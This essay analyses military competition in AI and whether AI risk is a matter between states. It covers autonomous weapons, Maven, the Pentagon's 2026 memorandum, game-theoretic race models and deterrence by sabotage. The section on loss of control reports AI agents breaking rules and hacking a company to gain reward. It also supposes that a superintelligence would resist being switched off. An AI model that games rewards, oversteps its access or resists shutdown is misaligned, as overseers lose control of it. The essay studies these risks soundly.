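# Military competition in AI and the case for treating AI risk as a geopolitical matter

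## What militaries are competing over, and what "a geopolitical matter" means

Military AI is software that armed forces use for tasks that normally require human intelligence, such as recognising patterns, making predictions or taking action. This broad definition comes from the US Department of Defense, or Pentagon, which the administration has called the Department of War since late 2025. Pentagon officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, that the department had reported 378 separate uses of AI as of February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published that October.

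China, Russia and a growing number of other states are deploying the same kinds of software while watching what the others do. Many people conclude that the risks of AI have become a geopolitical matter, meaning one between states, but they disagree about how to respond. Some want rivals to reduce the risks together, and others want their own side to get ahead first. A third group objects that talk of rival states and clever machines hides the role of the people who decide to use the machines.

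### The kinds of military AI

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Russia's Lancet drone is an example. *US, China race to build AI weapons*, an April 2026 New York Times report by Frenkel, Mozur and Satarian, cites US officials who said that Russia is building Lancets that can circle in the sky and pick targets by themselves. Operators originally piloted the Lancet, and the autonomous targeting came later, according to *Mutually automated destruction*, a longer version of the same report published in The Indian Express.

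Weapons with some autonomy are much older than the present competition. The Patriot missile system and the US Navy's shipborne Close-In Weapon System, both from the 1980s, can detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any person. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on emerging weapons at the Pentagon, use these systems in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (2026) to argue that autonomy is a matter of degree. They think the useful question is how much discretion a weapon has in choosing what to hit.

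A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends options, such as targets, for a human to approve. The best known is Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 because it was collecting more drone footage, satellite imagery and intercepted signals than people could interpret. Maven detects and labels objects in images and video, and flags unusual activity for analysts. Google worked on it first but withdrew after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over in 2019. US Central Command has since used the Maven Smart System in Operation Epic Fury, its campaign against Iran.

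Horowitz and Kahn insist that a system like Maven is not a weapon. Staff use the software to find and choose targets after someone has decided to begin a military operation, and operators fire a weapon, autonomous or not, only after that. Finding, choosing and striking targets are steps in the kill chain, which runs from detecting a target to assessing the result of the strike. The distinction between the software and a weapon is sound, but it relies heavily on the human who approves. People tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, which is called automation bias. If the approval becomes a formality, a wrong strike may leave a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which no person seems fairly answerable because a machine's behaviour came between the decision and the result.

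Armed forces also use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, for staff work. Capt. Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, said that his team built a tool that cut one reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* (2026). The figure comes from the tool's own developer, but it is plausible. Army recruiters also use a chatbot to find out which waiver an applicant needs. Most such uses are harmless, but a speaker from the software company Broadcom described a possible risk. If a model had access to an army's maintenance schedules, supply data and deployment plans, each of them properly protected, someone could ask it which units will struggle over the next 60 days, and the answer could reveal weaknesses that no single document contained.

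Horowitz and Kahn see little reason at present to put language models into weapons themselves. A weapon runs a narrow program on its own hardware. Using a general-purpose model instead would greatly increase the testing and evaluation needed, before and after the weapon enters service, to check whether it works as intended. They also do not yet see what such a model would add in combat.

Cyber tools help people break into computer networks or defend them. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China issued a joint report on Chinese AI models, with an annex on the developer Zhipu and the cyber force of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military. According to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), a news summary of that report, procurement records show the PLA seeking servers that could run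 DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, two Chinese families of language models, for uses including "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" on cyber ranges, the closed networks where units practise. Procurement records are decent evidence of what a military wants but poor evidence of how well the systems work once delivered.

These kinds are worth separating because they differ in what a rival can find out about them. Satellites can photograph drones on an airfield, and intelligence officials told Frenkel and colleagues that American, Chinese and Russian spies each follow what the other two countries build, parade and sell. Photographs don't show a targeting program, which engineers can copy to a thousand machines or rewrite overnight without necessarily changing how the machines look. Counting drones has limits too, since a tally of Lancets would have missed the change from pilots steering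 them to the drones picking their own targets.

Counting software is not very useful, because a list like the Pentagon's 378 uses would count a chatbot for recruiters and a target-recognition system as one each. Private companies built more than 90 per cent of the most prominent advanced models of 2025, and there is no general measure of how well and how reliably they perform, according to Al Bayan's *خطأ خوارزمي قد يشعل حرباً.. الذكاء الاصطناعي يختبر أمن العلاقات الأمريكية الصينية*, a summary of an analysis in *The National Interest*. So governments focus on hardware instead. The United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, and in November 2026 it moved to extend the restrictions to overseas data centres where Chinese firms can rent computing power, which a count of chips in China would miss.

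### Who is competing

The United States and China are the main competitors in military AI. It is unclear which is ahead, because many programmes are still in development and the budgets are classified. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed every branch of the US military to adopt AI and to "accelerate like hell". In September, he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's AI and drones (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*, The Epoch Times).

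Chinese officers speak of "intelligentised warfare", meaning the use of AI throughout weapons, command, the kill chain and logistics. PLA exercises in 2026 included AI that recognises targets and divides fire among them, crewed and uncrewed systems working together, and decision-support systems for commanders. China also showed Atlas, a drone swarm, and Jiutian, a large drone that releases smaller ones. These details come from *الجيش الصيني ورقائق إنفيديا الأمريكية.. جبهة جديدة في سباق التفوق العسكري*, a summary by the Syrian state news agency SANA of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026). Congress created the commission to examine the security side of trade with China, so this is an American account of a rival's military. According to the report, Chinese researchers regard a shortage of varied, real-world data as an obstacle to training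 uncrewed systems, and data from Russian drones in Ukraine might help to fill the gap.

In 2014, Russia's planners set a goal of making 30 per cent of the country's combat power autonomous by 2025. An uncrewed armoured vehicle they tested in Syria in 2018 lost its signal and missed its targets. The war in Ukraine has done more than that plan to advance uncrewed weapons on both sides. Ukrainians, short of guns and money, turned hobbyists' racing drones into weapons that became deadlier than artillery, and some of those drones now have autonomous functions. Russia also adapted, using weapons such as the Lancet attack drone.

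India, Israel and Iran are investing in military AI too. Several European states, including Poland, Germany, France and Britain, are rearming because they are less sure than they were that the United States under Trump would stand by NATO, a motive that has little to do with AI. Because much of the technology is commercial, countries such as Turkey and Pakistan can develop capabilities that once only a great power could afford.

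The New York Times report also gives an example of one state reacting to another. At a military parade in Beijing in September 2025, Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong Un watched Chinese forces display drones that could fly autonomously alongside fighter jets. Three US defence and intelligence officials told the newspaper that Pentagon officials had concluded that the American programme for uncrewed combat aircraft was behind China's, and that Russia was ahead in building factories for advanced drones. US officials then pressed domestic companies to speed up. In March 2026 Anduril, a Californian defence start-up, began making a self-flying drone called Fury at a plant outside Columbus, Ohio, three months ahead of schedule. One defence official called this part of an effort to close the gap with China.

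This is what political scientists call a security dilemma: the steps one state takes to be safer make other states less safe, and they respond. But the example is weaker evidence than it seems. A parade six months earlier can hardly have prompted the plant, so at most it explains the hurry. The account of American motives comes from unnamed officials, and defence officials who describe a gap are also arguing for closing it. Such American fears have been wrong before. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, many Americans believed in a "missile gap" in Moscow's favour when the United States was ahead. A drone that can fly itself beside a jet also does not necessarily choose whom to kill, and a parade is poor evidence of whether it does.

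### Three claims that people run together

The case for treating AI risk as a geopolitical matter rests on three claims, each of which needs its own argument: militaries are racing, the race raises the risk from AI, and states should therefore handle that risk as a matter between them. People often assert all three together, and stories like that one make it easy to move quickly from the first to the last.

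"AI risk" covers several problems, including weapons that fail, decision-support systems that recommend the wrong target, and escalation (an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, intended or not). Some people also use the term for the possibility that humans lose control of very capable AI altogether. Horowitz and Kahn regard the debates over loss of control and autonomous weapons as being about different problems, and an argument about one does not automatically apply to the other.

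Even if militaries are racing, the risk might not rise, because a weapon that fails gives them no advantage. Russia gained nothing from an armoured vehicle that missed its targets. A military that fears its rival has a reason to test thoroughly, and the Pentagon has long presented its "Responsible AI" guidance as a way to speed adoption, on the theory that soldiers use tools they trust. But competition could also lead to a race to the bottom on safety, in which competitors each cut testing or safeguards for fear that the others will field their systems first. Which of the two happens is an empirical question that the existence of a race does not settle.

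Even if military competition does raise the risk from AI, it might not follow that states should address that risk through agreements with each other. Much of the remedy could be domestic. In June 2026, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human judgment and accountability as AI enters warfare. Congress has not passed them, but it could do so without China's agreement. States can also police only what they can see, so a government might reasonably prefer its own rules to a treaty limiting software that inspectors cannot count, even if it agrees that competition made the rules necessary.

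Military AI can pose risks even if the competition over it is not an arms race. Michael Wallace defined an arms race in 1979 as abnormal and simultaneous growth in the military spending of comparable rivals, driven by their rivalry. Horowitz, in The Indian Express, instead compared AI with electricity, a general-purpose technology that nobody describes as an arms race. Maven fits this comparison quite well, since the Pentagon began it to cope with a flood of data. But an officer can trust a bad recommendation from an AI system whether or not a rival prompted its purchase. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, warned in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on what machines recommend. He added that concrete scenarios are still lacking for how an AI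 error might start or prolong a war, which leaves the argument about risk unfinished.

### Two readings of "a geopolitical matter"

On the cooperative reading, AI risk arises between states, so states must reduce it together. No government can make itself safe alone if its caution only lets a careless rival pull ahead. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026), written by an American and a Chinese author, considers steps that both governments could take. Xi Jinping used the language of cooperation when he met Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. He said the two countries should work together to prevent AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, according to China's state news agency, Xinhua, as reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*.

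On the competitive reading of "a geopolitical matter", the main AI risk is that a rival gets ahead, so the state must win. The day after the meeting, Trump told reporters, "Whoever wins SI wins." SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's term for AI.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expressed both readings in one interview. He said that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. He also said that American laboratories must keep their lead, as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that the agreement had nothing to do with the competition, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement, so its exact terms rest on his description.

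Bessent's position is consistent, since two rivals can compete hard and still rule out a few things they both fear. But competition and cooperation are harder to keep separate than he suggested. Liao told VOA that the PLA wants AI partly to decide and act faster than its adversaries. Human approval takes time, so if both sides promise to require it, each gives up some of the speed it is competing for. People who hold the competitive reading count chip export restrictions as a reduction in AI risk because they slow the rival, while people who hold the cooperative reading have to ask whether the restrictions also give the rival a reason to hurry and to stop talking.

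The accountability objection to both readings is that they treat states and machines as the actors, when particular people buy an AI system, set the rules for its use and approve what it recommends. Accountability here means the duty of identifiable people or institutions to explain a decision and bear consequences for it. Critics who raise the objection want that duty to fall on the people who make these decisions, whatever a rival does.

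## The case that military competition makes AI risk a problem between states

The cooperative reading rests on the security dilemma, which the political scientist John Herz named in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He thought the dilemma arises wherever groups live side by side with no authority above them, because none of them can feel fully safe, even if none wants a war.

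In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) used two games to work out when states can escape the dilemma. In a Stag Hunt, hunters who all stay at their posts catch a stag and eat well, but if one chases a rabbit, the others get nothing. They all prefer the stag, but a hunter who suspects another will leave has a reason to leave first. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does best by cheating while the other cooperates, so two rational players who meet only once will both cheat. Jervis thought the strongest pressure on states comes from the fear of being exploited, which happens when a state holds back and loses out because its rival does not.

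In 1903, a British army memorandum considered building a railway near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, Britain would gain. If only Russia did, Britain would be much worse off. If both did, Britain would have spent a good deal of money with no change in its position. The memorandum favoured building and never mentioned that neither side might build.

A state that becomes safer at a rival's expense has not necessarily done any harm. Charles Glaser raised this problem with Jervis's definition in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997). Weakening a rival may simply deter it from attacking. It does harm if the rival responds by building up until neither side is any safer, or by developing something worse. In the First World War, Germany turned to chemical weapons partly because it feared French work on poison gas, which increased suffering on both sides and gave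 neither a great advantage. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* (2004), Glaser asks whether a build-up is the state's best way to protect itself, and he accepts that sometimes it is. So anyone using the security dilemma to argue about AI has to show that the rival's response leaves both sides worse off.

### The argument and its premises

Different writers supply different parts of the argument, but it runs roughly as follows:

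1. AI gives an advantage to those who field it early.
2. No state can verify that a rival is holding back.
3. Each state therefore accepts more risk from its own AI than it would if it had no rival.
4. The harm falls on everyone, including bystanders.
5. No single state can remove the pressure.

If all this is true, reducing the risk takes action between states.

The best-known evidence for an early advantage in AI is a comparison with the industrial revolution in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021). Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, but grew by only 7 per cent in Russia. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 per cent of the world's land. This is good evidence that a country benefits from adopting a general technology decades before others, but much weaker evidence that a military benefits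 from fielding a targeting program a year before its rival. Scharre also expects the larger long-run gains from AI to come from civilian uses.

But the argument may hold even if the advantage is not real, because leaders act on how vulnerable they feel. In 2016 Robert Work, then the Pentagon's second-ranking official, asked what the United States would do if its competitors turned to "Terminators" that made decisions faster than humans, "even if they're bad". A government that worries about losing to such machines is already under the pressure the argument describes.

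The claim about verification is the best supported of the five. Jervis found that the security dilemma eases when defence has the advantage over attack and when defensive forces look different from offensive ones. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but that navy could also raid any coast and cut off any colony, so Germany had reason to fear it whatever Britain intended. AI is harder to assess than a navy because so much of it is software. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe say that AI falls into an arms control "dead zone". Nuclear technology needs visible facilities and has few other uses, whereas military and civilian AI are often the same thing, so inspectors would have to examine a country's military and economic secrets.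 Vaynman and Volpe also think that states and companies could agree to make military systems recognisable, for example with distinct hardware, so the claim that no state can verify is true of AI as people build it now but might not stay true.

A state that can't tell whether its rival is holding back will keep competing for fear of being exploited. Scharre expects militaries to accept systems more prone to accidents than they would otherwise tolerate, because they want to field them before a competitor does. He grants that militaries also want equipment they can trust, which makes them less willing to accept such systems, so the claim that competition lowers their safety standards needs evidence from actual weapons programmes.

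An AI failure that starts or widens a war clearly harms bystanders. It is less clear that more ordinary failures harm everyone. When a drone picks the wrong target, the people nearby suffer, but people on another continent may hardly notice. Surveys of experts don't settle the matter. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 specialists to rate 24 risks, and competition to develop and deploy AI quickly ranked among the five most severe. On average, the specialists gave it a 16.6 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took new precautions, with a catastrophe defined as roughly a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses. But the category covers races between companies as well as between states, and the figures are the panel's opinions. The panel put the chance below 10 per cent with practical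 precautions in place, so it seems to have thought that something could be done about the competitive pressure.

Scharre explains the last premise by comparing armies with stock markets. When automated trading makes prices fall too quickly, regulators temporarily halt all trading, and stopping puts no trader at a disadvantage because everyone stops. States have no regulator above them, so any such pause has to come from the states themselves.

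No single state can remove the pressure, but one state can do a good deal to reduce it. Jervis thought that a country that could survive being cheated had time to wait and see what its rival did. In the American debate over a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, opponents said the United States had such a margin even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain. Scharre's most urgent recommendation is for the Pentagon to test its AI systems better, which requires no one else's consent. A state acting alone can make its own systems safer but not its rival's, and that part of the problem does lie between states.

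### From the 2015 open letter to a danger without an arms race

AI researchers made an early version of the argument in an open letter on autonomous weapons, which Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh presented at a conference in Buenos Aires in July 2015. *Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015) reports that more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and 11,000 other people had signed it by then. The total later passed 34,000.

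The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) said that autonomous weapons would become feasible "within years, not decades", and that a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable" if any major power pushed ahead with them. It argued that, because these weapons need no rare or costly raw materials, every significant military would mass-produce them and they would eventually reach terrorists, dictators and warlords. The letter called them "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. It cited as precedents the agreements against chemical and biological weapons, which most chemists and biologists had supported.

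The letter's predicted timing was about right, if the American officials who describe Lancets choosing their own targets are correct. Its case for a ban is less convincing. The weapons' low cost makes them likely to spread, but it also makes a ban hard to enforce, because inspectors would have no equivalent of enriched uranium to look for. The letter also offers little support for "virtually inevitable" beyond that low cost.

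Scharre opens his 2021 article by quoting the letter, but he rejects the term "arms race", arguing that military spending on AI is far too small to meet Wallace's definition. He still sees a danger, because rivals that are not in an arms race can be in a security dilemma that leaves them all worse off. They might automate until wars move too fast for humans to control, or they might field AI systems they had not properly tested.

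In his version, the belief in a race itself causes harm, because a government that thinks it is losing has a reason to skip tests. He therefore advises governments to avoid talk of an "AI arms race". That is a problem for the letter, whose signatories used the phrase as a warning. He also asks for much less than they did. He wants states to share some information about how they test, make joint declarations and agree on codes of conduct, and he thinks the United States should keep competing while it tries to make the competition safer.

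Scharre's argument is better because it holds even if nobody can show that a race exists. Its weakness is that security dilemmas are common. Rivals have lived with them over ships, missiles and satellites, and Scharre accepts that the United States should keep competing in space and nuclear weapons as well. He argues that AI is worse because of its speed in battle and because machine learning is immature and fails in ways that existing tests were not designed to catch.

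### The wider version: war, domination and loss of control

Some writers apply the same reasoning to AI systems that don't yet exist. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would do most mental tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and superintelligence would be far more capable than AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence would expose both countries to three dangers.

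One risk for a government that starts such a race is being overtaken, since at most one country can win.

Another risk is war. Because AI is hard to count and measure, both rivals might enter a confrontation believing that they would win, for example if a secret cyberattack had crippled one side without its knowledge. A state that saw its rival about to gain a decisive lead might also attack first, as states have done before. Rendall and colleagues are cautious about this last possibility. Leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are unlikely to go to war over it, and it is difficult to imagine the United States or China bombing a nuclear-armed rival's data centres because of research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba, and a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, where the two countries might fight for other reasons.

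Unlike earlier arms races, an AI race carries the danger that people lose control of the technology itself. Developers train AI systems by rewarding behaviour they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Rendall and colleagues argue that systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, citing the August 2026 reports on how OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. A superintelligent system with the wrong goals could do great damage without malice, simply by using resources that people need, and it would have a reason to stop them from switching it off. A race would leave less time to solve this problem, encourage secrecy and make joint research harder, and the least cautious developer might then decide the outcome for everybody.

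Like the military argument, this one assumes that restraint is hard to verify, that rivalry makes states accept more risk, and that no authority can make them all stop. The prize is larger, since the winner might dominate the world instead of gaining an edge on the battlefield. This argument also assumes that superintelligence is achievable, perhaps quite suddenly, and that its makers may be unable to control it.

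The new premises are much less certain than the shared ones, and the survey estimates for them are opinions about systems that do not exist. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, the combined estimate was a 50 per cent chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Forty per cent of the AI researchers surveyed saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

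James Fearon, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, also doubts how much a state would gain by winning the AI race. He thinks even very advanced AI would not let a state reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons or block every missile, because the defender has too many countermeasures, such as decoys, and the attacker could never test the plan. If he is right, the winner of the race could not safely invade the loser. Rendall and colleagues reply that leaders who merely fear a disarming strike may still be quick to fire in a crisis.

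They also doubt that China is racing. They find little public evidence that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and none of the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that American-associated actors created almost all of the story that China is racing. They therefore warn of a race that Washington might provoke. Their doubt is consistent with what is known of China's drones and targeting software, because a country can compete hard over weapons without trying to build a superintelligence.

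### Whether racing is rational at all

The argument so far assumes that a state that fears its rival does better by racing. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, though they accept most of the wider argument. They use a mathematical model to argue that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in each country's own interest.

In the model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and if the winner takes everything, the loser gets 0. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its superintelligence, which costs both states an amount *C*. When the two are equally capable, racing against a rival that pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to about 82 per cent. The formulas in the paper's appendix then give these expected payoffs for one state, at two values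 of *C*:

| | *C* = 1 | *C* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, the rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.33 |
| It pauses, the rival races | 0.06 | −0.43 |

If losing control is only as bad as winning is good, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, as in Jervis's Prisoner's Dilemma. If losing control is five times as bad, each state does best when both pause and races only if it expects the other to race, which is a Stag Hunt. With these settings, racing is the only stable outcome when *C* is below about 1.6, and pausing is the only one when *C* is above about 8.9. Between those values, either outcome is possible, depending on whether the states trust each other. Each state still needs some assurance that the other has stopped, so verification remains a problem, though a milder one because neither is tempted to cheat if it expects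 the other to pause.

A pause is easier to achieve when the winner gains less over the loser. If the loser keeps 30 per cent of the value of winning, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Fearon's doubts about the decisive advantage would therefore strengthen the case for a moratorium, even though they look like an objection to the wider argument. A clear lead makes a pause harder in one respect, because the state that is behind may keep racing even when the leader would rather stop.

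The model shows that fear of a rival doesn't automatically make racing rational, but not that governments are close to a moratorium. The 15 per cent risk comes from expert surveys, and the model assumes that a pause removes the danger completely, so that one side later wins in safety. No one knows whether a pause of any length would achieve this. In practice, governments' choices depend on how large they believe *C* to be. Roussel and colleagues think that governments' estimates are rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments set up from 2023. But Rendall and colleagues find that the Trump administration has shown little concern about control. The two papers are not independent, since Leonard Dung is an author of both. Two of Roussel's co-authors also work at the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2025 for a prohibition on superintelligence.

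The result also does not apply to most military AI. An autonomous drone that fails may kill the wrong people and embarrass the army that sent it, but it does not ruin both countries. The harm from failure is therefore small compared with the advantage each side hopes to gain, and the model would predict a race. The closest military equivalent is AI in the control of nuclear weapons, where one mistaken launch could destroy both sides, whichever of them built the system.

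## The case for moving faster than rivals

Roussel and colleagues' model suggests that states have reason to race over most military AI. People who hold the competitive reading conclude that their own side needs to win. They accept that military AI is dangerous, but they weigh that against the danger of falling behind. A year of extra testing makes a state's own systems less likely to fail, but during that year its soldiers may face an enemy with better tools. The delay makes the state safer only if system failure is the larger danger, and on this view it usually isn't.

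### Why falling behind could be the greater danger

Michèle Flournoy, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, argued in a 2023 statement to senators that without faster adoption of AI, the United States could lose the military superiority that protects it and its allies. She worried that China would become more capable of attacking American networks and critical infrastructure.

Deterrence means persuading a rival not to attack by making an attack look too costly or too likely to fail. If AI lets an army find and strike targets much faster than its opponent can, its leaders may believe they would win quickly. The opponent then needs systems at least as good to keep them from trying. Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, makes this argument for mass-producing autonomous weapons, so that China would see no prospect of taking Taiwan by force. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer,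 believes that the West has already "empirically lost deterrence" against China and blames regulation and bureaucracy, according to the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute. Both men's companies sell the military the kinds of systems they say it lacks, which gives them a financial interest in the argument but doesn't make it wrong. Deterrence is hard to measure because the clearest evidence that it has failed is a war.

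Harvard students pushed the argument further in a debate on whether the Trump administration's AI strategy is enough to protect national security. According to the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*, the "pro" team held that technological inferiority is the most dangerous risk and that being first is the best deterrent. The United States therefore can't wait for proper legislation, because an imperfect strategy today is better than a perfect one tomorrow. The opposing team replied that winning a race is not a strategy, and that technology produces security only with rules, authorities and supply chains behind it. (The organisers assigned the sides, so these are arguments rather than convictions.)

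Parity is a different aim from being first, because both rivals can have it at once. A state that is falling far behind may also decide to act against its rival while it still can. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) point out in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The deterrence argument is therefore a good reason to keep up with a rival, but a much weaker reason to try to get far ahead.

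Supporters of speed also worry about what a rival would do with a lead. In a January 2026 speech, Hegseth asked whether new technology would strengthen free societies or serve "malign regimes" that want it for control and coercion (Department of War, *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*). Hendrycks and colleagues think a state with sole possession of superintelligence could reshape world affairs on its own terms, and that AI surveillance might make a totalitarian regime impossible to remove. This worry is much more serious for superintelligence than for drones. The argument also depends on the state that speeds up remaining the more careful one. If the United States took the lead by dropping its safeguards, it would have less claim to be the safer leader.

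The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, set up by Congress and chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt, tried to avoid that problem. In its 2021 final report, it called for both faster adoption and stronger testing, so that commanders would have good reason to trust the systems they received. Flournoy likewise wanted the Pentagon to adopt "responsible AI" faster. She attributed the delay partly to a shortage of technical staff, which the government could fix without giving up any safeguard.

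### The Pentagon's memorandum of January 2026

Hegseth is less patient with testing than the Commission was. In a memorandum of 9 January, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), he told senior commanders and officials that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future", and "therefore speed wins". He wants them to treat adoption rates and the length of each improvement cycle as decisive.

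The memorandum launched seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each with a single leader, monthly progress reports and a six-month deadline for a first demonstration. In Swarm Forge, combat units work with technology companies to test new ways of fighting. Agent Network develops AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, for work ranging from campaign planning to the kill chain. Hegseth expects another project, Open Arsenal, to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".

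He also ordered the Pentagon's AI office to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to be ready for deployment within 30 days of their public release because, in his view, the department can't work with models that are months or years old. The Pentagon must be able to deploy new models that quickly but doesn't have to deploy every one. This ability will be a primary criterion in future purchases. Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of government procurement, called 30 days "an extraordinary pace" for a department that had spent years building its testing frameworks, according to WashingtonExec (2026).

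Hegseth does not distinguish between a chatbot that helps recruiters with waivers and an agent that helps choose targets. The deadline is sensible enough for the chatbot, since a bad answer is easy to correct. It is harder to defend for the agent, because a new model may behave differently from the one it replaces.

Under the heading "Wartime Approach to Blockers", Hegseth lists obstacles he wants officials to remove, including those in data sharing, security authorisations, contracting, and "test and evaluation and certification". A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive "non-statutory requirements", meaning the Pentagon's own rules but not laws. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, counted nearly two dozen AI provisions in that year's defence authorisation act, many of which speed adoption while others require standards for governing it. According to Courtney, in *The AI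 Acquisition Nexus*, these include binding requirements for AI cybersecurity and for teams to assess AI systems. The board can't waive these statutory requirements, but it has broad power over the Pentagon's own rules. Tillipman noted that Hegseth doesn't mention any safeguard that must replace a requirement the board waives.

Hegseth also treats suppliers' restrictions as an obstacle. He ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services within 180 days. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, the law firm Holland & Knight's advice to contractors, warns that this could conflict with companies' safety rules. Such a conflict soon arose when the AI company Anthropic refused to drop contractual limits on using its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk and turned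 to other suppliers, according to CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. Some of the Harvard debaters defended the principle behind the Pentagon's position, arguing that the makers of rifles and artillery have no veto over how soldiers use them and that commanders and their lawyers already apply the laws of war.

### What Hegseth meant by "imperfect alignment"

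In the paragraph on speed, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. If Hegseth meant the word in this sense, he was accepting weapons and planning tools that might pursue the wrong goals.

Some readers do take it that way. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*, an article on a later Navy strategy that repeats the line, applies it to the AI systems themselves. The Pentagon's AI office has a lexicon that defines alignment by how well models represent "human preferences or values", though the memorandum itself contains no definition, as CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) points out. (CNAS, the Center for a New American Security, is a Washington research institute.)

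The context suggests that imperfect alignment instead means one office going ahead before all the others have agreed. The surrounding sentences are about adoption rates and measures of deployment speed, not how AI models behave. In his speech three days later, Hegseth introduced the same comparison by complaining about "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years". Elsewhere in the memorandum, he uses the word for agreement between policies. The strategy is "aligned with" the administration's AI plan, and older guidance must be brought into line.

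That is probably what he meant, but he never explains the phrase, and officials who repeat it may understand it differently. GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy CTO* places the Navy's version among changes to governance and risk management, which would fit either meaning, so the line is poor evidence that the Pentagon knowingly accepts AI with the wrong goals. Hegseth's list of blockers is better evidence of how much risk he will accept, because it explicitly includes testing. An official who waives a test accepts a greater chance of the failures it would have caught, including a system that has learned the wrong goal.

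### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues also want the United States to compete. They call for AI-enabled weapons and domestic factories for advanced chips. But they oppose a race to superintelligence, and they think another kind of deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), could prevent one. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which neither side dares to attack because the other would retaliate.

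Suppose the United States began a crash programme to build superintelligence and produced the AI that Hendrycks and colleagues imagine, which does research at 100 times human speed and runs in 10,000 copies. Even if the copies together sped up progress only tenfold, they would fit a decade of AI development into a year, and rivals might never catch up.

China would then have a strong reason to stop the programme. If the Americans lost control of the system, China would suffer along with everyone else, and if they kept control, they could use it to dominate China. China could secretly sabotage the training of the models, then launch open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think this would be fairly easy, because satellites can spot such a large project and an attacker can reach it. American leaders who foresaw the sabotage would have little reason to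 start the programme, and Chinese leaders considering their own would face the same threat.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the two countries are already in roughly this position. To keep it stable, they want governments to make clear in advance how they would respond to each step a rival might take. They also want data centres built far from cities, and some way for rivals to see what goes on inside the centres.

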